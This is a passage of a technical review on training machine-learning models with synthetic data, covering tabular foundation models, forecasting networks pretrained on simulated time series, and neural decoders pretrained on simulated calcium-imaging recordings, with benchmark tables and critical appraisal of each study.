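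TabICLv2 is further evidence that real tables aren't essential for training. It was trained only on invented tables and wasn't tuned, but it beat RealTabPFN-2.5 on two benchmarks of real datasets, TabArena (51 datasets) and TALENT (300). RealTabPFN-2.5, a later model in the TabPFN line, had been trained further on real data, then tuned and combined into an ensemble. RealTabPFN-2.5 stayed ahead when only 16 rows had known answers. A better prior should matter most in tables that small, but TabICLv2 also hadn't been trained on any.

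### Where the rankings stand

Progress since then has been quick. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* reported that its model, again trained only on invented tables, led every other model on TabArena. Google's *TabFM* (2026), which has 400 million weights to TabICLv2's 28 million, ranked first among untuned table models. Amazon's *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that performs about as well. Both companies trained only on invented tables. TabPFN-3.5 then beat TabFM by 84 Elo points.

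Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues compared their largest Kumo Tabular model with the October 2026 leaderboards. It came first on TabArena with an Elo of 1962, but LimiX-2 scored 1952 and Kumo won 49% of their direct comparisons, so the two are effectively tied. The best tuned trees and conventional networks were more than 300 points behind even the smallest Kumo model. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. Kumo also came first on seven other benchmarks, although the team had used parts of three of these eight benchmarks during development.

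Companies report their own models' results on leaderboards that change every few weeks, so the ranking of the top models means little. Their lead over conventional methods is much larger than the differences among them, and several independent teams have also found this lead.

Some of these models also work well on tables with more columns or categories than their training tables had. Kumo trained on tables with at most 100 columns, yet it led a biomedical benchmark whose tables have up to 10,000. Mitra-v2 trained on at most ten categories and ranked first on TALENT's datasets with more than ten.

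### Which parts of the generator matter

In the experiments behind TabICLv2, replacing the data generator affected the results more than any other single change. When Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues trained their new network on data from the generator of its predecessor, TabICL, it did worse than TabICL. But training the old network on data from the new generator did not improve it. A more varied generator seems to help only if the network can use the variety.

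In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) changed only the generator and kept the network and training budget fixed. Their own generator, O'Prior, has several parts they could switch on and off. Its simplest version uses one kind of function per table, while "mixed" tables combine several kinds in one causal graph. The "realism" part adds heavy tails, missing values and wrong labels. The "shift" part makes the test rows differ from the answered rows. The table gives average ROC AUC on two collections of real datasets, where guessing would score 0.5.

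| Generator | TabArena (21 datasets) | OpenML-CC18 (31 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, first version | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| O'Prior, one kind of function | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| One kind, with strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| One kind, with shift | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| One kind and mixed | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| One kind and mixed, with strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
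| One kind and mixed, with shift | 0.819 | 0.806 |

In tests by Bouadi and colleagues, adding tables that mix kinds of function helped most. Realism and shift helped when each table had only one kind. Once mixed tables were included, realism had an uneven effect, and shift lowered ROC AUC, accuracy and a third measure on both collections. These scores don't support their conclusion that mixing, realism and shift each contribute independently.

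The experiment also used only 40,000 tables per generator, about one for every 900 that TabICLv2 trained on. A network trained on tables from the first TabPFN generator scored barely above guessing here, although the same generator had produced a strong model when training used millions of tables. Experiments this small partly measure how quickly a network can learn from a generator, rather than how good it eventually becomes. During development, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues found that their additions to the TabICLv2 generator made only a marginal difference in short training runs but mattered more in long ones.

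A generator doesn't have to resemble real tables closely. Zhao and colleagues described each table by 21 statistics, such as the share of missing cells, the skew of the columns and how strongly columns depend on each other. They counted a real dataset as covered if it lay closer to some invented table than that table's fifth-nearest invented neighbour did. TabICLv2's generator covered 57.9% of TabArena's classification datasets, the most of the four generators they examined. So the model did very well on a benchmark where over 40% of these datasets had no close match in its training. (The percentage depends heavily on the definition of "close", and ranges from 36.8% to 84.2% for other choices.)

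Models with better coverage were generally more accurate, but mostly because TabICLv2 had both the best coverage and the highest accuracy. After Zhao and colleagues subtracted each model's average coverage, the link largely disappeared. Coverage of a particular dataset was therefore a poor guide to which model would do best on it.

For most generators, the largest remaining difference from the uncovered datasets was in the distributions of values within single columns. This mismatch evidently did little harm, which fits the structure hypothesis. A comparison by Bouadi and colleagues also supports the hypothesis, but weakly, because it covers only two generators, which differ in many other ways. On four real tables, TabICLv2's generator better matched the distributions of values, but O'Prior better matched the correlations between columns and produced the more accurate model.

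### Aiming the generator at weak spots

Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, change the generator during training so that it makes more of the tables on which the network does badly. Looking for the highest loss wouldn't work, because that would select tables of pure noise, which nobody can predict. They look instead for the largest gap between the network and the best of several conventional methods:

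gap = loss of the network − lowest loss among the conventional methods

The search varies the generator's settings, such as the share of categorical columns. For each of 100 settings, the program makes 20 tables, fits all the conventional methods to them and measures the average gap. The network then trains on new tables, with each setting drawn in proportion to exp(η · gap). A large η concentrates training on the settings with the largest gaps, so the researchers limit it to keep the tables varied. The search then repeats with the updated network.

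Conventional methods learn from the same rows as the network, so subtracting their loss in the formula is fairer than subtracting the loss of a predictor that knows the true causal model. No method can identify that model from a limited number of rows, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor would have a higher loss than one that already knew it.

Training TabPFN v2 further on 90,000 extra tables raised its average rescaled AUC from 0.903 to 0.930 on TabArena and from 0.748 to 0.817 on a second benchmark. The conventional methods used their default settings, so these scores don't show how the improved network compares with well-tuned trees. The gains suggest that TabPFN v2's original generator made too few tables of some useful kinds.

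### New groups and very large tables

A weakness of the Bayesian argument is that the usual generators draw the answered rows and the test rows from the same causal model and split them at random. But a hospital may want predictions from a model whose answered rows all come from other hospitals. This distribution shift is within the real data and is separate from the difference between invented and real tables.

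*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 real datasets. Some test on whole groups, such as hospitals or countries, that are absent from the labeled rows, and others test on later dates. Table models including TabICLv2 clearly beat conventional methods on half of the datasets, matched them on another fifth, and clearly lost on the remaining 42.

Only two properties significantly predicted poor results: test rows from new groups and more than 100,000 training rows. Change over time looked harmful at first, but 57% of the datasets split by date were also very large, and the effect was no longer significant after the analysis accounted for size. The models weren't clearly worse than their rivals at handling change over time, but this doesn't show that they cope with it well.

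Newer models have the same two weaknesses. Kumo ranks first on BeyondArena overall but fourth on new groups and ninth on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Its training tables had at most 60,000 rows and no grouping. It does much better on data with dates, where it ranks third, 3 Elo points behind the leader. TabPFN-3.5's generator added grouped tables, and the model matched the best conventional methods on new groups in datasets of up to 100,000 rows. However, on some of these datasets the model was also given each row's group, which the benchmark normally withholds.

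Besides the generator, a difference in tuning may help explain the table models' losses on new groups. The benchmark's makers tuned the conventional methods, but not the table models, on validation data that also came from unseen groups. This let them pick settings that cope with the shift.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues gave nine table models rows with known answers, then tested them on rows from the same population and from a different one, such as voters in the American South when the known answers came from other regions. ROC AUC was between 0.003 and 0.060 lower on the different population, depending on the dataset. The study covered only three datasets and no conventional methods, so it can't show whether such shifts hurt table models more than tree-based ones.

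### Confounding, selection and missing values

A confounder is a hidden cause of two things that makes them vary together. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. The drug will then predict death even if it helps, and a model that uses this link will be accurate as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way. The model can become inaccurate when prescribing changes, and its predictions are misleading if someone reads them as the effect of the drug. The generators already produce such links, because many variables in their causal graphs never become columns.

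Selection causes a similar problem. A bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, but it wants predictions for every applicant. A generator that splits its rows into training and test sets at random never produces this situation. The shift part of O'Prior covers related situations, with hidden confounders and with columns whose link to the answer weakens or reverses in the test rows. But Bouadi and colleagues tested it only on ordinary benchmarks, which weren't designed to include such shifts, so their results don't show whether it protects a model on shifted data. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues mention an earlier model, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, whose generator lets the causal model change over time, but they leave such shifts to future work.

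Missing values are common in real tables and often carry information. A laboratory result may be missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test. None of the four generators that Zhao and colleagues examined produces missing values, and TabICLv2 fills each gap with the column's mean, which hides that the value was missing. Kumo's generator removes values from about a quarter of its tables in several realistic patterns, such as recording a result only for patients with a certain diagnosis, and the network receives a marker for each gap. Kumo tested this together with other changes to the generator, so it is unclear how much training on missing values helps by itself. TabICLv2 ranks highly on average without any such training, but an average over many datasets can hide failures on the few where the gaps matter most.

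## Forecasting: simulated series against short and long histories

A forecasting network takes the past values of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, and predicts the next ones. As with tables, developers can train such a network entirely on simulated series and use it zero-shot on real ones. The history serves the same purpose as the answered rows in a table, so a zero-shot forecaster always has some target data as input. The from-scratch control learns only from the real histories, so its accuracy depends heavily on their length.

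### How programs simulate a series

Ansari and colleagues at Amazon introduced KernelSynth in 2024, along with a forecasting model called Chronos. KernelSynth draws series from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of times follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(t, t′) sets the covariance between the values at times t and t′. One example is the periodic kernel

k(t, t′) = exp(−2 · sin²(π|t − t′|/p) / ℓ²)

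where p is the period and ℓ controls the smoothness. It equals 1 when the two times are a whole number of periods apart, so the series repeats exactly. Other kernels produce slow drifts or pure noise. The program picks several kernels at random and adds or multiplies them. Adding a periodic kernel to a slow one, for example, gives a repeating pattern on a drifting level.

KernelSynth is slow because its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of times. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) needed 8.2 seconds and 5.7 gigabytes of memory to generate one series of 9,919 values with it. KernelSynth remains popular as a supplement to real data. *Reverso* (2026) describes adding a million series made with this kind of method, and *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes adding 10 million.

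Another advantage of Gaussian processes over real data is that the program can calculate the mean μ and standard deviation s of each future value Y, given the history. Training normally compares the forecast ŷ with one random future, using (ŷ − Y)². Biswas and El Karoui (2026), in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, replace this with its average over all possible futures, (ŷ − μ)² + s². The gradient is the same on average but less noisy. Their networks reached the same error with 38% to 46% less computation, although they measured this on new Gaussian-process series, not real ones.

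SarSim0, the simulator that Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, built, uses seasonal autoregressive processes. In an autoregressive process each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a random shock:

y_t = φ₁ · y_(t−1) + … + φ_p · y_(t−p) + ε_t

A seasonal version uses the values one or more seasons back. Weights chosen at random often make the series explode. Even the simple rule y_t = 1.1 · y_(t−1) multiplies the starting value by almost 14,000 in 100 steps. SarSim0 avoids this by factoring the rule, with L standing for a shift back by one step:

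1 − φ₁L − … − φ_pL^p = (1 − r₁L) · … · (1 − r_pL)

The process is stable if every r, which may be a complex number, has an absolute value below 1, so the program draws each r within that limit and multiplies out the brackets to get the weights. It then combines a fast series b with a slow one e, either by adding them or as (1 + ω · e) · b. The second form can imitate traffic with a daily rhythm that is stronger on weekdays. Finally, the program adds bursts and spikes that depend on the current level. It is fast enough to generate about a billion series during training.

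Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, mixed ten types of generator to train a prior-fitted network of the same name. The mixture includes KernelSynth, causal graphs of Gaussian processes (a generator called CauKer), sawtooth waves, sudden steps, spikes and methods borrowed from sound synthesis. It also includes a stochastic differential equation:

dy = θ(t, r) · (μ(t, r) − y) · dt + σ(t, r) · dW

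Like the variance in the Heston model, y drifts back towards a level μ at speed θ while random shocks push it away. Here the level, the speed and the size of the shocks also change over time, and they can jump when a hidden state r switches. The final training set had about 10 million series of up to 2,048 values, many distorted by steps such as reversing time or clipping extreme values.

### Results on real benchmarks

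The standard benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 23 real datasets. It scores models with two measures. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is

MASE = average |y − ŷ| over the forecast / average |y_t − y_(t−m)| over the history

where m is the length of a season. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead measures the error of the whole forecast distribution. GIFT-Eval divides both by the scores of Seasonal Naive, a method that simply repeats the last season, so a score of 1 means no improvement over it. The scores below come from Moroshan and colleagues and from Oreshkin and colleagues. PatchTST is a transformer for time series, and AutoARIMA is a classical method that fits an autoregressive process to each series.

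| Model | Training data | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempoPFN | simulated | 0.533 | 0.788 |
| TimesFM 2.0 (Google) | mainly real | 0.550 | 0.758 |
| PatchTST | SarSim0 | 0.573 | 0.837 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base (Amazon) | mainly real | 0.574 | 0.808 |
| PatchTST, from scratch | each dataset's own history | 0.587 | 0.848 |
| MOIRAI-Large (Salesforce) | mainly real | 0.599 | 0.874 |
| PatchTST | KernelSynth | 0.702 | 0.977 |
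| AutoARIMA | each series' own history | 0.912 | 1.074 |
| PatchTST | ForecastPFN's generator (2023) | 1.060 | 1.346 |

PatchTST trained on SarSim0 narrowly beat its from-scratch control, and N-BEATS beat its control by much more (a CRPS of 0.602 against 0.815). Simulated series could therefore replace real ones without fine-tuning, which was not true for the option-price and airfoil networks.

The choice of generator mattered a lot, with CRPS ranging from 0.573 to 1.060 for the same network. Some of SarSim0's lead over KernelSynth may come from quantity, since Oreshkin and colleagues could make only 10 million KernelSynth series. They used the same training settings for SarSim0 and the ForecastPFN generator, so that comparison doesn't have this problem. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) also reports that the choice of generators had a large effect, with two other networks and equal training budgets.

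Models trained partly on real series still hold the top places. On fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, TempoPFN came fifth of 14 methods and won 62.4% of its comparisons, against 87.7% for Amazon's Chronos-2. In April 2026 Chronos-2 also led the pretrained models on GIFT-Eval. But *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that Chronos-2's training data included part of the GIFT-Eval training set. Training only on simulated data rules out this kind of overlap.

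Classical methods remain strong on more regular data. Oreshkin and colleagues also tested on the M-Series, over 100,000 mostly business and economic series from forecasting competitions. AutoARIMA had a MASE of 0.843 there, better than the 0.869 of the best network trained on SarSim0.

### Removing one generator from TempoPFN

Moroshan and colleagues retrained TempoPFN with a shorter training run, leaving out one generator at a time. Removing the stochastic differential equation generator raised the CRPS by 26%, from 0.577 to 0.729, and raised the MASE to 1.031, slightly worse than Seasonal Naive. Removing any other generator raised the CRPS by 2% to 14%. Replacing the network with a transformer of a different design changed the CRPS by only 0.7%, so the simulated data mattered far more than the architecture.

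The 26% probably reflects more than what that equation contributes. A network trained on CauKer alone had a CRPS of 0.600. The network trained on every generator except the differential equation did much worse, even though its data included CauKer. Nine of the ten networks that kept CauKer but lost one other generator did worse than CauKer alone. Missing dynamics can't explain this, because CauKer alone lacks even more of them. The mixture may have diluted the most useful series, or some runs may have been unlucky. It is hard to tell because the results don't include the spread between repeated runs.

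### Two unfavourable studies

Simulated series had looked much less promising two years earlier. In *Towards Foundation Time Series Model*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 500,000 series made from random repeating waves and simple trends. Its mean absolute error averaged 0.881 across eight standard datasets, compared with 0.820 for ForecastPFN and 0.386 for PatchTST trained on the real data.

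They also cut the real training data to see how little was enough. On hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, their zero-shot model and a network trained on 192 real values had almost the same squared error (0.899 and 0.905). With 384 values, the network trained on real data had a clearly lower error (0.609 against 0.778). They concluded that anyone with even a little real data should train on it. That was reasonable for the generators of the time, but the ForecastPFN generator also did very badly in the later comparison with SarSim0.

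Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026), in *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, tested co-training instead of pretraining. They added simulated series to the real training data of seven datasets, one dataset at a time, and tested five network designs. When all the real data was available, adding simulated series raised the error in 67% of trials. TimesNet and iTransformer, which combine information across several parallel series, improved in 67% and 71% of their trials. DLinear, which treats every series separately, improved in only 7%. When the simulated set was as large as the real one, average results ranged from 2.3% better for TimesNet to 19.2% worse for DLinear.

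Models that process each series in isolation can benefit from pretraining on simulated data, since PatchTST, which works this way, was the best of the networks trained on SarSim0. Cazaux and colleagues conclude that this design prevents models like DLinear and PatchTST from benefiting, but the amount of data more likely explains the difference in results. They used hundreds of simulated series and ten passes through the data, while SarSim0 supplied about a billion series.

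Their most striking positive result is also weak. TimesNet trained on 10% of a weather dataset plus simulated series had an error of 0.2841, just below the 0.2850 it reached with all the real data. The gap is smaller than the typical variation between their runs (0.0013), and they had picked the best result from several amounts of simulated data. Across datasets and levels of scarcity, adding simulated data helped TimesNet in only four of 16 cases.

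The harm varied by generator. Simulated series with seasonal patterns and trends raised the error by 10.5% on average, and those with sudden regime changes raised it by 17.0%. The real datasets have strong seasonal patterns and few regime changes, so the simulated series did the least harm when their structure matched that of the real data.

### When the sign changes

In October 2026, Sprangers and colleagues varied the length of the history while keeping the simulated data fixed across several kinds of series, which none of the studies above did. They used SynForecast, a library of 32 generators developed by their employer, the forecasting company Nixtla, and they disclose their employment as a competing interest.

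The real data came from M4, a competition with 100,000 series. At each of five frequencies, from hourly to quarterly, they took 300 series and cut the histories to six different lengths. They compared three versions of NHITS, a small neural network:

- from scratch, with 300 training steps on the real histories
- zero-shot, with 1,000 steps on about 1,060 simulated series
- fine-tuned, with the same pretraining and then 300 steps on the real histories at a tenth of the learning rate

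They repeated everything 30 times, each time with new samples of series, new simulated data and new starting weights. They also ran the first two versions with LightGBM, which uses gradient-boosted trees. The table gives the difference in error between two versions of NHITS, as a percentage of the second-named version's error. A positive number means the first-named version had the lower error.

| Frequency | Shortest history | Zero-shot against scratch (shortest, full) | Sign changes at | Fine-tuned against zero-shot (shortest, full) |
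|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 values | +32.5, −7.3 | 84 values | −25.5, +9.8 |
| Monthly | 36 values | +26.1, −8.9 | 172 values | −26.6, +8.7 |
| Weekly | 104 values | +6.5, −17.2 | 220 values | −3.0, +13.5 |
| Daily | 28 values | +34.1, −17.4 | 317 values | −45.3, +13.4 |
| Hourly | 96 values | −51.0, −358.6 | never | +26.4, +72.2 |

With a few dozen values per series, simulated pretraining beat training from scratch by up to 34%. With full histories it did worse than training from scratch at every frequency, which is negative zero-shot transfer. Excluding hourly data, it went from better to worse somewhere between 84 and 317 values per series.

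Sprangers and colleagues hoped to find a rule for predicting this point. They measured history in values, seasonal cycles and multiples of the forecast length, and decided before the experiment how closely the results for different data frequencies had to agree. No measure met that standard. For example, the change came after 4 seasonal cycles for weekly data and 45 for daily data.

The sign changed where the control caught up with the zero-shot NHITS. NHITS took as input only as many recent values as it had to predict, between 8 and 48, so the zero-shot version could hardly use a longer history. Its error on quarterly, monthly and daily data stayed at a nearly constant multiple of Seasonal Naive's, while the control kept improving as its training data grew. TempoPFN can take up to 3,072 past values, so a longer history can improve its forecasts without any training. The figures of 84 to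 317 therefore may not apply to large models.

On the shortest quarterly, monthly and daily histories, fine-tuning raised the pretrained network's error by 26% to 45%. The fine-tuned network still beat the control, so pretraining had helped, but 300 steps of fine-tuning on so few values removed much of the benefit. Using held-out data to choose the number of steps, with zero as an option, might prevent this, although Sprangers and colleagues didn't test it. With full histories, fine-tuning lowered the error at every frequency, and the fine-tuned network did about as well as one trained from scratch, except on hourly data.

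### The classical methods

In practice, a classical method would usually have been a better choice than any of these networks. Sprangers and colleagues compared the networks with Seasonal Naive and AutoETS, which automatically chooses a form of exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values more weight. They used the shortest and full histories at five frequencies. AutoETS had the lowest error in seven of these ten settings and Seasonal Naive in two. In the remaining setting, daily data at full history, NHITS trained from scratch had a MASE of 1.150 against 1.205 for the better classical method, but the difference isn't statistically clear.

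With 36 monthly values, AutoETS had a MASE of 1.152, compared with 1.410 for the best network or tree model. The gains of up to 34% are therefore relative to a weak control. Sprangers and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend none of their trained models at this scale.

NHITS was very small, with between 156,000 and 191,000 weights, about 700 times fewer than Chronos-2. The paper suggests that simulated pretraining may need large models, long input windows or both to compete with classical methods. The TempoPFN and SarSim0 results fit this, but nobody has yet run a large model on the same shortened histories. The experiment also did not include a network pretrained on other real series, so it can't separate the value of simulation from the value of pretraining in general.

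### The missing daily cycles

On hourly data, simulated pretraining did worse than Seasonal Naive at every length of history, because of two separate faults. The zero-shot network's error was 2.4 times that of Seasonal Naive with 96 values of history and 5.4 times with full histories.

The ratio grew with the length of the history because the program rescaled the inputs by the mean and spread of the whole history. A longer history therefore changed the scale of the 48 values that the network read. When Sprangers and colleagues rescaled each window by its own mean and spread, the ratio stayed at about 2 for every length, but the network was still worse than its control.

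The larger fault was in the simulated data. Real hourly series usually have a strong daily rhythm, which one can measure after removing the trend:

seasonal strength = 1 − variance left after removing the season / variance before removing it

The median strength was 0.92 for the real hourly series and 0.03 for the simulated ones. Sprangers and colleagues set every periodic generator to a 24-hour cycle, but few of the generators were periodic.

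They then made a second simulated set from the same series, adding a time-of-day pattern with probability 0.8 and a day-of-week pattern with probability 0.7. The median seasonal strength rose to 0.60. Both models' zero-shot errors fell in all 30 repeats, whatever the length of history. LightGBM's error dropped by 52% to 63%, and NHITS's by 43% to 62%.

With the original rescaling, NHITS now behaved much as it did at the other frequencies. It was 16% better than its control with 96 values and 70% worse with full histories, and the difference changed sign at 323 values. The fine-tuned network had been 10% to 26% worse than the control without the cycles, which is negative transfer in the strict sense, but was 9% to 21% better with them.

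Even after the repair, the zero-shot network still had 1.3 to 2.0 times the error of Seasonal Naive. LightGBM still did worse than its own control at every length, and so did NHITS when it rescaled each window separately.

### Missing structure or wrong frequencies

The two hourly faults fit the structure hypothesis quite well. Input scale is a distributional property, and rescaling each window was enough to stop the error from growing, with no new simulated data. A daily cycle is a structural property, a relation between each value and the one 24 hours earlier. Fine-tuning on real series full of daily cycles didn't make up for their near absence from pretraining, at least not in 300 steps.

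But the original set did contain some series with a 24-hour period, so the fault could also be described as including too few of them. The network read only 48 values, or two daily cycles. Two similar humps can easily arise by chance in a series with no cycle, and a network trained on few truly cyclic series is less likely to predict a third. Similarly, a table model relies most on its generator's frequencies when a table has few rows with known answers. Giving the network more past values might therefore have repaired some of the damage.

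The follow-up can't separate these explanations, because the added patterns made cycles more common, stronger and more varied at once. A simple test would be to increase the share of the periodic generators already in the set without adding anything new.

Cycles also matter in the larger simulators. When Oreshkin and colleagues removed the step that combines fast and slow series, PatchTST's CRPS on GIFT-Eval rose from 0.576 to 0.647, while removing the bursty noise raised it only to 0.594. TempoPFN has no generator designed for several overlapping seasons, and it does poorly on series that have them. On long forecasts of electricity use at 15-minute intervals, its CRPS was 1.010, compared with 0.656 for TiRex, a model trained partly on real series.

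## Neural recordings: when the distribution of values must match

The cycles added in the hourly forecasting experiment changed structure and frequencies at once. Bae and Cha tried to vary structure and distribution separately with TransferForge, a generator they described in November 2026 that has a separate control for each. They used it to pretrain one network for recordings of mouse neurons and another for a standard collection of classification tasks. The shape of the distribution seemed to matter only when the network didn't rescale its input, which was the case for the neuron network.

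### Decoding what a mouse sees

Calcium imaging records many neurons at once through a microscope. The neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. For each neuron, software computes how far the brightness F has risen above its baseline F₀:

ΔF/F = (F − F₀) / F₀

A typical trace stays near zero most of the time and has occasional tall spikes, so its values have a very heavy tail.

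The real recordings come from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection covering over 100,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. In one of its experiments, described in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), a mouse watches striped patterns drift across a screen in one of eight directions. The network must identify the direction from the traces, and random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.125. The task is hard partly because half of the sessions contain fewer than 62 neurons, and some as few as five.

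Bae and Cha used POYO+, a network that Azabou, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions*. POYO+ multiplies each ΔF/F value by a set of learned weights without rescaling it first, so a spike 20 times taller produces an input 20 times larger.

### Three properties of a recording

Bae and Cha describe a recording of N neurons by three properties. The first is coupling, the average strength of the correlation between neurons:

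coupling = average of |corr(x_i, x_j)| over all pairs i ≠ j

The second is the effective rank, which estimates how many independent patterns of activity the recording contains. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix (the amounts of variation along each pattern), then

effective rank = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

If 100 neurons are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective rank is 100. If all 100 are copies of one neuron, one eigenvalue is 100, the rest are 0, and the effective rank is 1.

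These two properties overlap more than the paper suggests. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to N, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations, so the second formula can be rewritten as

effective rank = N / (1 + (N − 1) · average squared correlation)

One property therefore depends on the average absolute correlation and the other on the average squared correlation. Bae and Cha found a strong negative correlation (about −0.85) between the two properties in a worm's brain. They present this as a limit of real data, but much of it follows from how the properties are defined.

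The third property is the shape of each neuron's distribution of values. With z = (x − mean) / standard deviation, they measure it by

skewness = average of z³

excess kurtosis = average of z⁴ − 3

signal-to-noise ratio = (99th percentile − median) / standard deviation of the values below the median

A normal (Gaussian) distribution has zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis. In the real session that Bae and Cha used for calibration, the median neuron had a skewness of about 6.8, an excess kurtosis of about 97 and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6.8.

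### The generator

TransferForge builds on CauKer, one of the generators used to train TempoPFN. It makes a simulated session in four steps:

1. The program draws a chosen number of independent source signals, each a stretch of smoothed random noise.
2. It computes every other neuron j from a random selection of earlier ones, p, using x_j = φ(Σ w_jp · x_p + b_j) + c · σ_j · η_j. Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, w and b are random numbers, and the last term is noise private to that neuron, with strength c. Fewer sources and less private noise give stronger coupling.
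3. For the calcium-shaped version, it keeps only the rare moments when a signal passes a high threshold. It turns each into a pulse that rises and then fades, as the glowing protein does, makes a few of the pulses huge, and adds background noise. The Gaussian version skips this step.
4. It copies the file of a real session and overwrites the traces, giving each simulated neuron the mean and standard deviation of the real neuron it replaces.

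The last step keeps the original file's format, sampling rate, neuron identifiers, and stimulus times and types, so the simulated sessions can run through POYO+'s existing software. Each neuron's level and spread still come from the real recordings, so Bae and Cha's statement that no real neural activity remains is true only of the traces. Both versions have the right levels and spreads, so comparing them tests the effect of the distribution's shape.

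The simulated traces are also unrelated to the stripes listed in the same file, so pretraining on these traces can't have taught POYO+ how neurons respond to moving stripes. Any benefit must come from something more general.

### Results on calcium recordings

After pretraining, Bae and Cha fine-tuned all the weights on 139 real sessions held out from pretraining. They fine-tuned the from-scratch control in the same way. The table gives the average test accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds.

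| Pretraining data | Accuracy | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 ± 0.025 | 3 |
| 77 real sessions | 0.386 ± 0.018 | 3 |
| Calcium-shaped simulation | 0.407 ± 0.015 | 3 |
| Gaussian simulation | 0.353 ± 0.105 | 3 |
| 19 real sessions | 0.239 ± 0.114 | 5 |
| 19 real sessions and calcium-shaped simulation | 0.343 ± 0.052 | 5 |
| 19 real sessions and Gaussian simulation | 0.220 ± 0.106 | 5 |

Pretraining on the calcium-shaped simulated data beat no pretraining (p = 0.007), and this is the best-supported result. It also did slightly better than pretraining on 77 real sessions, but with three seeds each the difference isn't significant (p = 0.20), and Bae and Cha claim neither superiority nor equivalence. The simulated data replaced real sessions only in pretraining, and every network was still fine-tuned on 139 real sessions.

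The evidence that the shape of the distribution has to match is much weaker. Two of the three networks pretrained on Gaussian data did as well as those pretrained on calcium-shaped data. The third stayed near chance for most of fine-tuning and, judging by the published mean and spread, ended at roughly 0.23. Much of the difference between the means, 0.407 for calcium-shaped data and 0.353 for Gaussian data, therefore comes from that one run. Calcium-shaped data may make training more reliable, but three runs are too few to establish that.

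The gap was larger when Bae and Cha mixed the simulated data with 19 real sessions, with 0.343 for the calcium-shaped mix and 0.220 for the Gaussian mix. A t-test on the published means and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.06. They emphasise that pretraining on the Gaussian mix did worse than no pretraining, but so did pretraining on the 19 real sessions alone, at 0.239. Adding Gaussian data to those sessions made little difference, while adding calcium-shaped data removed most of the harm.

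The control may also be weak. Fine-tuning lasted only 15 passes through the data, and some runs never got above chance. *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining* (Bae, Richards and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same task, reported an accuracy of 0.492 for a model trained from scratch, although with more recordings and a different training setup. Pretraining may mainly have given POYO+ a head start that longer training would reduce.

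### Properties that changed together

Keeping only the peaks above a high threshold gives the traces their calcium shape, but it also reduced the coupling between signals from 0.89 to 0.18, because even strongly correlated signals often pass the threshold at different moments. Background noise reduced the coupling further, to about 0.05. Without background noise the coupling survived, but the signal-to-noise ratio rose to about 174, far above that of real recordings.

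Bae and Cha couldn't test the effect of structure on this task. They varied the number of sources from 1 to 64 and found no effect on accuracy, but after the calcium step all these datasets had nearly the same coupling. The Gaussian data had 60% more coupling than the calcium-shaped data, so the datasets in the main comparison differ in structure as well as shape.

Matching only part of the shape didn't help either. Data with the right skewness and kurtosis but the wrong signal-to-noise ratio did worse than Gaussian data, and so did data with only the right ratio. Both should have performed between the Gaussian and the fully matched data if a closer match were always better. In another test, all the datasets had matched shapes but differed in how often spikes occurred, and none did clearly better than no pretraining. Bae and Cha conclude that a matching shape isn't sufficient. They haven't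 determined whether their main dataset did better than these because of its spike density or the amount of pretraining.

The match was also loose. The simulated traces had an excess kurtosis of about 140, compared with 97 in the calibration session. The median across 40 real sessions was only 12, though it was measured over shorter stretches of recording.

The earlier study by Bae and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a general rule that shapes must match. They divided the real neurons into cell types with fairly regular activity (average kurtosis 7) and cell types with rare, large bursts (average kurtosis 149). Pretraining on the regular neurons and fine-tuning on the bursting ones gave an accuracy of 0.555, better than training from scratch, despite the mismatch in shape. Pretraining on a random selection of neurons and fine-tuning on the rest gave 0.254, although the two groups should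 have had similar shapes. The comparison isn't clean, because the regular and bursting neurons also differed in cell type and the pretraining made some use of the direction labels.

### A task with rescaled inputs

Bae and Cha's second task was to classify short series, such as heartbeats or sensor readings, from 22 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection. They pretrained PatchTST, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on the features it computed. PatchTST rescales every input window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

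Accuracy on this task was highest with four sources, about 4% above both the untrained network and the datasets with the most sources. With 1,776 windows, simulated data did about as well as a collection of real economic series (0.813 against 0.808), but neither helped much, since the untrained network scored 0.805. With about 10,000 windows, the simulated data reached 0.842.

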